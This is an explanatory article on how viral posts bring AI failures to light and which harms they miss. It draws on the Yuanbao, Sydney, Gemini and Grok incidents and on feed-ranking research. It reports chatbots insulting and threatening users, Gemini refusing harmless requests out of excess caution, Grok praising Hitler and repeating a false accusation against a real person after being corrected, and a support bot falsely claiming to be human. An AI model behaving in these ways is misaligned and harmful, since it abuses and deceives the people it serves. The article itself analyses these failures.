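# Viral posts as a way of detecting AI harms, and what they miss

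## How does a bad AI output become public news?

AI systems such as chatbots and image generators sometimes produce outputs that are wrong, insulting or dangerous. The company behind a system may find these in its own records, but the public often finds out when a user posts a screenshot on social media and the post spreads. Several of the best-known AI failures became public largely in this way, including the hostile messages from Microsoft's Bing chatbot ("Sydney") in 2023, the historically inaccurate pictures of people from Google's Gemini in 2024 and the antisemitic posts from xAI's Grok in 2025.

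A viral post is one that spreads far beyond its author's usual audience because other people reshare it, the platform's software shows it to more users, or the press covers it. Viral posts are one harm-detection channel, meaning a way for people who can act on a harm caused by an AI system to find out about it. Those people may include the company's engineers, regulators, and other users who can stop relying on the system. A harm surfaces through a channel when it becomes publicly known that way.

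A genuine screenshot shows that something happened once, but not its prevalence, the share of conversations or users in which the harm occurs. A screenshot of an insult looks the same whether the system insults users in one conversation in a thousand or one in a hundred million. Counting viral posts does not help much either, because the cases people see differ systematically from the cases that exist (selection bias). If funny failures spread and dull ones do not, a collection of viral failures will make AI systems look funnier, and perhaps less dangerous, than they are.

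Some harms rarely enter the collection. A quiet harm has no single striking output, so no one screenshot shows it. For example, a chatbot might give slightly worse advice to people who write in imperfect English. A cumulative harm arises from many small effects that add up over time or across people, as when months of flattering replies slowly warp somebody's judgement. The two often overlap, but a harm can be quiet without being cumulative, such as a single wrong answer that reads just like a right one.

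AI harms also come to light when companies search their conversation logs, users complain, outside researchers test systems, plaintiffs sue and force the release of documents, or reporters investigate. Someone is in charge of each of these channels and can put a threat to life ahead of a rude reply. Nobody designed viral posting to detect harms, and nobody runs it for that purpose. Platforms run the feeds, but not to sort AI failures by urgency. Viral posts are also public from the start, so a company may learn of a failure at the same time as everyone else. By contrast, a log entry can stay inside the company forever, and a lawsuit or newspaper investigation usually reaches the public only after much private work.

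### From an output to a post

A case from January 2026 shows the whole route from bad AI output to public news. It did little damage, so readers can follow the steps without first settling how bad the harm was.

Yuanbao is a chatbot that the Chinese social media and gaming company Tencent builds into its messaging app, WeChat. A user with the handle Jianghan asked it to fix code for an emoji feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. According to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026), Yuanbao's replies included the word "stupid", told Jianghan to "get lost" and suggested using a plugin instead. On 2 January 2026, Jianghan posted the exchange on RedNote, a Chinese platform also known as Xiaohongshu. RedNote had more than 300 million monthly users, according to company figures in DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu’s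 brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025).

A bad output can become public news only if a person sees it, which excludes many harms. Software that ranks job applications may treat an applicant unfairly, for example, but the applicant receives a form letter at most. Whoever sees the output must also notice that something is wrong with it. Recognising an insult takes no expertise, but if Yuanbao had instead returned code that fixed the double-click and left a security hole in the website, Jianghan would probably have used it without noticing the more serious failure. People can also notice a bad output and blame themselves for it. Jianghan evidently expected others to say the user was at fault, and stressed in the post that the prompts contained no prohibited or sensitive language, according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026), a reprint of the South China Morning Post's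 report.

Next the user has to capture the output. Jianghan had screenshots and a screen recording, and the insults were short enough to fit on one screen. This step fails when the user has closed the window, when the system spoke aloud, or when the problem is spread across three months of conversation and no single screenshot would mean anything to a stranger.

The user then has to post the exchange, which requires an account, a belief that posting is worthwhile, and a willingness to let strangers read it. A request to debug an emoji button isn't embarrassing to share, but a conversation about debt or illness can be, so many of the people with the most to report have good reason not to post. An author can also change their mind after posting. Jianghan's original post had disappeared from RedNote by Monday morning, but this made little difference because other users had copies, and Business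 Insider still saw screenshots circulating there on Tuesday.

Most posts go no further than their author's own followers. *Cascades* (Rotabi, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) examined 16 days of Twitter logs from the summer of 2016 and found that fewer than 1% of tweets gathered more than eight retweets. Yet about a third of the tweets people saw on their home timelines came from accounts they did not follow, through retweets. This difference reflects selection bias, since readers are more likely to see a post the more widely it has spread. The data are old, and the study excluded tweets ranked by Twitter's software, so the figures describe the effect of resharing alone.

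They also found that about 94% of views came within two steps of the original author, so few came through long chains of friends passing a post along. According to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020), the largest spreads depend mostly on broadcasting by organisations or celebrities with many followers. A report of an AI failure can therefore fail to spread simply because nobody with a large audience happens to see it. Thousands of individuals decide whether to pass a post on, and none of them is trying to measure AI harm.

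### How feeds widen a post's reach

Resharing now works together with feed ranking, the automatic process that decides which posts a platform shows to each user. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), a typical system removes posts that break the platform's rules, cuts the rest to a shortlist, and then orders the shortlist by a main measure, usually how likely the user is to like, reply to, reshare or otherwise engage with each post.

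X (formerly Twitter) offers the most detailed public example, because the company has released parts of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts. Models predict how the user will react to each. Filters remove posts that the user has already seen, that the system has flagged as unsafe, or that are too old, and one of the age limits is 48 hours. A report of an AI failure that has not caught on within about two days is therefore unlikely to spread through that feed later, however serious the failure.

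The ranking step comes down to a sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give it as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action and each w is the weight that X gives to that action. In the code that X released in 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

In an invented example, the model predicts that a user will like a screenshot of a chatbot's insult with probability 0.20, repost it with probability 0.06 and reply with probability 0.02. The weighted terms are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.27, so the post scores 0.43. A second post reports, accurately and without drama, that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a common medicine. Its probabilities are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and it scores about 0.16, so the insult ranks higher in the feed. X kept the additive form when it released new code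 in January 2026, and in August 2026 it published a reply weight of 5.0 in place of 13.5. With the other two weights unchanged, the scores would fall to 0.26 and 0.07, and the insult would still rank higher. Any positive weights would give the same order, because the insult is more likely to draw each of the three reactions. The sum has no term for how much damage the chatbot did, so a post's reach reflects severity only to the extent that people react more to severe things.

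Li and Gao point out that because X's ranking score is a sum, a high value in one term can make up for a low value in another. Likes and reposts take one click, often without reading, while replies take some thought. A post that people grasp at a glance can therefore score well from likes and reposts alone. Li and Gao rebuilt X's algorithm, ran simulations on posts about the 2024 US election, and found that posts from unreliable sources gained exposure in this way. They simulated only misinformation, so the result does not show that screenshots of AI failures gain similarly, though the mechanism would apply to any post that people react to before they think about it.

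There is better evidence for behaviour on the live platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and compared the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed considerably more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, yet participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. More recently, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's "For You" feed still carries significantly more toxic and polarising posts than its chronological "Following" feed. On this evidence, a furious post about a chatbot is the kind that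 ranking tends to favour.

Platforms do not rank posts by engagement alone. Meta, which owns Facebook, says that it also surveys people about whether a post was "worth your time", uses the answers in its predictions, and reduces the distribution of posts that it predicts to be problematic. That last measure could help a report of an AI harm, but it could also hold one back, since a screenshot of an abusive output contains the abuse. Outsiders usually cannot tell which has happened. Even for X, which has released parts of its system, Bekavac and Mayer list 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting that the company left out, and the parts that filter and rank posts are among the hardest to inspect. Findings about X also do not necessarily apply to RedNote, where Jianghan posted. RedNote does personalise its feed, and users in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025)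 described deliberately clicking on some posts and ignoring others to steer what it showed them next. Nobody outside the platform can say why the Yuanbao post spread as far as it did.

### The press and the company

Press coverage carries a failure to people who do not use the platform or, in RedNote's case, do not read Chinese. Reporters may pass over a story because they cannot confirm it, because the product is obscure or because there is bigger news that day. Several things favoured coverage of the Yuanbao incident. Yuanbao was one of China's most popular chatbots, and The Star knew of no earlier report of it insulting anyone. Li (2026) also pointed out in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* that on 27 December China's internet regulator had published draft rules for chatbots and similar services, which would forbid content that insults people. Business Insider reported the incident alongside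 the same rules. The press might well have ignored an identical screenshot from a little-known app in a month without such news.

Details can change as a post becomes news, and reports of the Yuanbao incident disagree on how many users were involved. The Star and Business Insider describe one user, whom the assistant insulted twice in two hours, according to The Star. *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (TechNode, 2026) describes multiple users sharing screenshots and recordings. For a reader who wants to know how common such outputs are, the number of users is the most important fact in the story.

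The company's response is usually the last step, but Tencent replied on Saturday, a day after Jianghan's post went up, while other outlets were still picking up the story. In the comments under the post, it apologised and said it had checked its logs and found that the user had done nothing to provoke the replies and that no human had written them (some commenters had suspected an employee). It blamed a "low-probability anomaly" in the model's output and announced an internal review. This was a quick response, whereas a complaint form might have brought Jianghan only a ticket number.

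A company can also stop the process here by saying nothing, by disputing the screenshot, or by apologising without fixing the fault, which is hard to see from outside. Tencent did not put a number on "low-probability" or explain the anomaly. The only explanation in the press was an analyst's guess, reported by Li, that the model had picked up rude language from programmers' notes in its training data.

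It happened again in February, on the eve of the Chinese New Year, when a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive picture and, unhappy with the results, revised his request several times. The final image carried an obscene insult about his mother in place of the greeting. He had given about five instructions in all, according to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026). Tencent again apologised in a comment under the post. It attributed the insult to abnormal output during a conversation of several turns and, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026), said it had taken immediate steps to correct the problem.

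Two incidents are not enough to tell whether the January review achieved anything. The first arose in coding and the second in image generation, so the causes may differ. Even if Tencent had made the fault ten times rarer, it could still turn up again among so many users. Judging the repair would require the rate of insults before and after it. Tencent could perhaps estimate that from its logs, but it can't be worked out from the two viral posts.

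## What did the Sydney, Gemini and Grok episodes reveal?

Tencent published so little about Yuanbao that outsiders can't tell whether Jianghan's post taught the company anything. Microsoft, Google and xAI explained their failures in more detail, and reporters and users then found things the companies had left out. This makes it possible to examine what the viral posts added in each case. Sometimes the people who could fix a fault learn of it from a post. In other cases they already know about it, or have access to the information, and the publicity only puts pressure on them to act.

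### Sydney, February 2023

Microsoft launched "the new Bing", a version of its search engine with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* (2023). The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model (software that writes by predicting the next piece of text) that its maker, OpenAI, did not release to the public until March. Microsoft (2023) later said it had worked with GPT-4 for months before that release. At first only selected testers in more than 169 countries could use the chatbot, while millions of other people were on a waiting list.

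Testers soon began posting screenshots of strange replies. In one, the chatbot argued with a user about the date and insisted that the year was 2022. Silicon Republic warned that such conversations were hard to confirm, though several users and news sites had reported similar ones. The best-known exchange was a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told him that he was not happily married and, as HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* recounted, stated a desire to steal nuclear codes. Because Roose worked for a newspaper, his account did not depend on strangers sharing it.

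Microsoft's first detailed response was a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which was online by the morning of 16 February, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) covered it. Much of the post was good news, including that 71% of testers gave the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. Further down, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone".

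Microsoft offered two explanations. A chatbot writes each reply from the text of the conversation so far, and Microsoft believed a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to copy the tone of the questions, so an angry user could get angry replies. Microsoft called this "a non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting" and told testers most of them would not run into it.

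A day later Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply (*The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*). After the fifth turn the user had to clear the conversation and start again. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February and attributes it to a "flurry of incidents" in which journalists and researchers had drawn out odd behaviour.

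Microsoft's cap on chat length kept users from reaching the point where the model went wrong, but it didn't change the model. Microsoft defended the cap with its own data: the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those figures measure how long people chatted, not how often a chat turned hostile. By Microsoft's own account the trouble could start at 15 questions, so more than 1% of conversations were at risk, though the share that actually went wrong may have been far smaller. The company could have looked for that share in its logs, but it told the public only that the cap was a response to "a handful of cases", in a follow-up post that TipRanks quoted. In the same post, Microsoft raised the limit to six turns a session after testers asked for longer chats. By the end of March the limit was 20.

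### The complaint on Microsoft's own forum

Microsoft could have learned about the hostile replies earlier. After the launch, Ben Schmidt, who worked at the software company Nomic, found a thread on Microsoft's public support forum dated 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch and a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus picked up the find. The software developer Simon Willison linked to the thread on 20 February and judged, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), that it contained all of the misbehaviour that had come to light in the previous few weeks.

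Deepa Gupta, who wrote the thread, was a user in India who had come across a test version of the chatbot. By Gupta's account, the replies turned rude after a message arguing that Sophia, a humanoid robot project, was better than Bing's AI. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot to Microsoft, its answer included "No one will listen to you or believe you" and "You are irrelevant and doomed," according to The Decoder. Windows Central noted that Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and threatened it, so the thread also fits the explanation Microsoft later gave in February, that the model copied the user's tone.

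Another user wrote in the same forum that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered did not seem to understand the complaint, and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes this exchange and also reports that Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, tweeted on 19 February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

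Microsoft's statements did not explain why nobody acted on the thread. The most likely reason is that the complaint went to people who had no connection with the chatbot. The representative had evidently never heard of the test, and "Sydney" was an internal code name. Gupta also misspelled it as "Sidney" in the title, so anyone on the Bing team who searched thread titles for the correct spelling would not have found the thread. Parakhin's later admission suggests that his team analysed feedback from the test but either did not include the forum or missed the thread.

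Someone may instead have read the thread and thought it was out of date. A Microsoft spokesperson told Matsakis that the tests in India had started in late 2020 and used "earlier models". A team about to install a much stronger model might not worry about how the old one behaved. There is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way. If they did, they were wrong, because the behaviour appeared again with GPT-4.

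Nobody outside the company pushed for an answer either. Microsoft had not publicised the test, so a reporter who found the thread in November would have seen a stranger arguing with an unknown bot. In February the same text was a news story because readers knew about Sydney by then. Viral posts can turn earlier complaints into evidence, but this benefit is easily lost if the complaints disappear. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, and Willison's page now links to an archived copy.

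Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised. In 2016 Microsoft had released a Twitter chatbot called Tay and taken it offline in less than 24 hours because users had baited it into racist posts. In its defence, Microsoft said it had examined the new Bing carefully before release. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that staff had studied potential harms and built "bespoke measurement pipelines" for them. Microsoft could have tested carefully and still been surprised if those measurements concentrated on short exchanges, but Smith, as Matsakis quotes him, does not say whether they did.

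By Parakhin's account, the team learned something new from the February posts. The posts also led it to act quickly. Microsoft wrote in its first-week post that a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab". That is a fair point about testing in general, but it is weaker as an excuse for Sydney, because Microsoft had already run the chatbot outside the lab and a user had written in to complain about it.

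### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, X users noticed that it had trouble drawing white people, even when historical accuracy required it.

The earliest thread that reporters dated came from Frank J. Fleming, who wrote on Tuesday 20 February that his new game was trying to get Gemini to make an image of a Caucasian male. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet with an obvious interest in the complaint, reported that his request for a pope produced a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman, and that his request for medieval knights produced two dark-skinned women and two dark-skinned men.

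By Wednesday many people were playing with Gemini's image tool. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that users had received pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. A former Google engineer complained that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, and Elon Musk called the product "woke" and "racist". The story then spread beyond X. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reports that the *New York Post* put it on its cover and that House Republicans reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

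Google first responded on Wednesday, when its communications team wrote on X that showing a wide range of people was generally good, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said that historical requests needed more nuance and that the company would tune the system further. On Thursday morning, Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people.

On Friday, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems, such as violent images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. This tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some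 harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan did not describe how Gemini produced the images, but others did. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini took the user's request, added its own interpretation and sent the result to a separate image generator called Imagen 2. Platformer likewise attributed the failures to Gemini rewriting prompts to make the images more diverse. A request for a pope could reach Imagen 2 as a request for popes of several ethnicities, and Imagen 2 would then have produced what the prompt described.

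Screenshots of Gemini's output could not show what Google had intended or what had gone wrong. Many people who saw a picture of a Black pope next to a flat refusal to draw a white man naturally took them for two results of one policy. Raghavan attributed them to separate errors, a failure to make exceptions and an excess of caution. Platformer's reporter had guessed on Thursday, from the wording of Google's first statement, that the refusals were a bug and not a policy, and hoped that Google would say so.

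The Gemini posts were very good evidence that the failures were real. Fleming's "game" invited others to repeat the test, and anyone with access to Gemini could type in a request and see the result, so people soon had no need to trust his screenshots. Roose's readers could not check his conversation in the same way, since they would have had to steer a chatbot through a long exchange that might go differently each time. By Wednesday evening, the open question was how many ordinary requests went wrong. The game's players were poorly placed to answer it because they were looking for failures.

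Google had plenty of warning that image generators produce stereotypes. Brookings points to 2023 articles on the problem in the *Washington Post* and Bloomberg. Bloomberg's analysis of Stable Diffusion found that it portrayed a world run by white male chief executives. Google tuned Gemini to try to avoid such results, and OpenAI was already using a similar remedy. Its image generator DALL-E 3 added gender and racial diversity to users' prompts, as Platformer's reporter had noticed when it came out. A tester at Google who asked for a few medieval kings would very probably have found the fault in an afternoon.

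Dave Willner, formerly head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable. Guessing from outside Google, he said the people working on it there probably had not had the resources to do it properly in the time available. In its public explanations that week, Google did not say whether anyone inside had noticed the fault before the posts, though Raghavan thanked users for their feedback.

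The clearer effect of the posts was to put pressure on Google. On Wednesday Google said the feature needed adjusting, and by Thursday morning it had switched off all pictures of people, including the correct ones. Nothing Google published in between points to a new finding about the cause, while the audience had grown overnight. Engineers may have tried a quick repair that didn't work, but even then Google might have left the feature on while it worked on the problem if the fault had drawn less attention.

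The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the following week that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes and more testing, according to NPR (2024). About six months later, in August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced the return of images of people, made with a newer image generator, Imagen 3. Paying users would get early access, starting in English. Google said it had improved its test sets and its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), 9to5Google reported. In October, most people still had to pay to use the feature.

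### Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Users can tag @grok in a post with a question, and Grok answers in a public post. A bad reply from Grok on X is therefore already public, and other users only have to repost it, whereas Jianghan had to capture Yuanbao's insults and decide to publish them.

In February 2025, users asked Grok to display its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X, and the reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. The instruction came from the system prompt, the text that an operator gives a chatbot before the user types anything. Czopek (2025) reports that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said the company had reverted it "as soon as it was pointed out by the users".

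On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting "white genocide" into its answers to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. The phrase refers to the unfounded claim that South Africa sponsors or organises the killing of its white farmers. One user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and Grok discussed farm attacks without mentioning baseball. Much the same happened when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

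The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI did not answer reporters for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on Thursday, more than a day and a half after the fault began, the company said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI's existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the person responsible.

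xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its review of changes to them and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. It published the prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Also in mid-May, Grok posted that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change had caused this.

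The May posts were unusually informative as a group because dozens of people who had asked about unrelated things, and had no reason to provoke the bot, got replies about South Africa. This suggested a common cause, most obviously a change to the prompt, whereas a single such reply under a baseball question might have been a random chatbot error. The screenshots could not show who had changed the prompt or what the new text said.

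Users of X probably discovered the unauthorised change to Grok, though xAI's staff may well have been watching the same replies. xAI did not explain in its statement how it noticed the change. But a change that bypasses review leaves staff no record to check, so its effects appear only in the outputs, and the people reading those were mostly users of X. xAI seems to have published its explanation and the prompts in response to pressure, since it had already dealt with the immediate fault and had spent a day ignoring questions about it.

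### "MechaHitler", July 2025

The July episode was worse, and the record of it is less clear. On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the weekend the company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. According to xAI, a separate software update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July.

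In July 2025 a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg posted that children who had died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas were "future fascists". Grok's replies commented on the surname with the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok answered Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character from the video game *Wolfenstein*.

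In the same run of posts, Grok posted that a woman in a screenshot of a video had written the flood remarks, and it tagged an X account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the tagged account seemed to have nothing to do with the woman. Users pointed out the mistake, and CBS News reports that Grok several times posted that it had been wrong and then repeated the claim, sometimes in the same conversation. Headlines focused on the praise of Hitler, but the false accusation had an identifiable victim. Anyone who reposted the reply to condemn it also spread the accusation.

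xAI said that its staff noticed the responses on Tuesday morning and began investigating. It disabled @grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, which makes the wait at least three hours from discovery to shutdown. About 45 minutes later the Grok account posted the company's first statement, saying that xAI was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could publish it. The statement credited "the millions of users on X" with helping the company to find and correct such problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

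xAI published a full explanation and an apology on 12 July. It said that Monday's update had changed code that ran before the model received a request. The update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which the software added to whatever Grok was replying to. It was live for 16 hours, which matches the two clock times. To find which instructions mattered, staff ran experiments that included ablations (removing parts to see what changes). They concluded that three lines mattered, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

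The line about tone explains much of what happened. If somebody wrote an antisemitic post and tagged Grok, the instruction pushed the reply towards the same tone. xAI said that its chatbot had reinforced hate speech already present in a thread. The instructions made Grok agreeable to people who posted antisemitic content, although they did not ask for such content. On 9 July, Musk similarly called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

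Attention also made the harm from Grok worse. Far-right figures noticed the replies early. Andrew Torba, who founded the social network Gab, wrote that "incredible things are happening", and the Hitler question came in the comments under his post. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users prompted it to write violent rape narratives. Each reply was a new public post that could also spread. xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for the shutdown, so the company itself thought users were adding to the problem. Publicity also encouraged people to seek out bad outputs from Sydney and Gemini, but another screenshot of one of Gemini's inaccurate popes harmed hardly anyone.

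There are good reasons to doubt that xAI's explanation is complete. The Daily Dot reports that people later found strange Grok posts going back to 5 July, two days before the update xAI blamed. An Associated Press report in the Salina Post (2025) lists antisemitic posts since the 4 July announcement, including the trope that Jews run Hollywood, but doesn't date each one. If some of those came before Monday night, the old instructions cannot be the whole cause. The obvious alternative is the weekend change to the prompt. According to NPR, the behaviour appeared to stem from that change, and xAI removed the line on Tuesday.

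Publishing the prompts in May did not help outsiders sort this out. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the text about not being afraid to offend people and did not find it. This is consistent with xAI's account that separate code added the lines. Anyone who relied on the published prompts would therefore have seen the "politically incorrect" instruction but missed the three lines xAI blamed.

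xAI had said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But on the day of the apology, Musk posted that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted by Maginative. The two claims are compatible. The code update could explain why Grok changed overnight, while the model's training would explain why a few lines about tone and candour were enough to make it praise Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made much the same point to NPR. He said that language models are trained on unfiltered text from the internet, and that the instructions appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part.

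By xAI's own account, users' posts helped it discover the fault in July, and it tested its repair by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. But the company had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May, and the July update still ran for 16 hours. Much of the record comes from screenshots, because xAI deleted many of the original posts. Screenshots cannot show how many antisemitic replies Grok wrote in total, and xAI did not disclose that number in its explanation, or how many replies Grok wrote overall.

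### The episodes compared

The response times below are measured from the earliest public post that reporters dated, so they may make the companies look slightly faster than they were. In each case the company first stopped or restricted something, because it could do that before it understood the cause. A fast response is therefore poor evidence that the company had found the fault.

| | Sydney, February 2023 | Gemini images, February 2024 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
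|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time from first post to response** | 86 days from the forum complaint to the cap on chats; 10 days from the launch | One day to a statement, two to the pause | Replies stopped within hours; explanation after more than a day and a half | Switched off on the day the main posts spread; full explanation four days later |
| **What the company could have known already** | The complaint on its own forum; Tay in 2016 | Published work on biased image generators; the result of a few historical test prompts | That an employee had changed the prompt on their own initiative in February | Both earlier Grok episodes; Tay; that old instructions were still in its code |
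| **Where the fault lay** | In the model's behaviour during long chats | In the tuning of the step between the user's request and the image model | In the system prompt | In surrounding code that added old instructions, by xAI's account; Musk also blamed the model |
| **What the screenshots could not show** | How many long chats turned hostile | That two separate errors were involved; how often ordinary requests failed | Who had changed the prompt, and what the change said | The added instructions; the share of replies affected |
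| **What virality added** | Discovery for the Bing team, by Parakhin's account, of a fault that a user had already reported; pressure to act | Pressure; whether also discovery is unclear | Probably discovery; pressure to explain and to publish the prompts | Discovery and test cases, but also more abuse |

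## What makes an AI harm easy to share?

Sydney's insults, Gemini's images of popes and Grok's praise of Hitler had different causes, but a stranger could understand any of them from one picture. Many other AI failures can't be understood that way. A harm's shareability is how likely people are to capture it, post it and pass it on once it has happened. This is separate from prevalence, so a rare harm can be much more shareable than a common one.

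The definition multiplies three probabilities:

shareability = P(someone captures the harm) × P(they post it, having captured it) × P(the post spreads, having gone up)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot produces 1,000 slurs a month. Users capture 1 in 5, post 1 in 4 of the captures, and 1 in 50 of the posts goes viral. That makes the shareability 1 in 1,000, so the public sees about one viral slur a month. Suppose the same chatbot gives a million plausible but wrong answers about tenancy law each month. Few users notice the errors, so they capture only 1 in 1,000, post 1 in 10 of those, and 1 in 1,000 of the posts goes viral. That makes the shareability 1 in 10 million, or one viral post every ten months. The public would see ten viral slurs for every viral wrong answer, although the wrong answers were a thousand times more common.

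Because the probabilities multiply, one that is close to zero keeps a harm out of sight however high the other two are.

### Seven properties

The cases that became famous suggest that an AI harm is easier to share when:

- it fits in one image
- it needs no background knowledge
- it surprises, angers or amuses people
- there is a famous company to blame
- other people can repeat it
- it touches a live political quarrel
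- it does not shame the person who posts it.

One small case has most of the features that make an AI harm easy to share. NDTV describes an American Express cardholder who used the company's support chat to fix a double payment. The chatbot said its name was David and assured the customer that it was human. The customer asked it for a three-line poem in a 5-7-5 pattern. It refused, then wrote one when the customer explained that this was a haiku. The customer posted screenshots of the beginning and end of the conversation on Reddit's "mildlyinfuriating" forum.

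Readers could see that the chatbot had given a false answer without any expertise or the middle of the conversation. The haiku was funny and the false answer was annoying. One commenter called the exchange hilarious but also wanted a law against such claims. People recognise the name American Express even if they have never used its support chat. As with Gemini, other people could try the same kind of test themselves. Another commenter had tried something similar on a Sony chatbot, giving it maths problems that no human agent would have agreed to solve.

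The customer also looked clever. Someone who had believed in David and confided in him would have suffered more and had a much more embarrassing story to tell. The American Express customer lost very little and, by their own account, got what they wanted. The only thing missing was a political quarrel, though the calls for a law might count as one.

Different properties of a harm affect whether people capture it, post it and pass it on. A harm is easier to capture if it fits in one image or if others can reproduce it at will. Shame mostly stops people from posting. Emotion, blame, politics and how much background a post needs affect whether strangers pass it on.

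The weakness of this list is that it is based only on posts that spread, and posts that didn't spread may have the same features. Perhaps most chatbot screenshots, including the thousands that nobody reshared, are short and funny and show a famous company's product. Testing the list requires comparing posts that spread with posts that did not.

### What studies of sharing found

Researchers have made that comparison for news articles, tweets and headlines. None of the studies below covered chatbot screenshots, so applying their results to AI harms is an inference.

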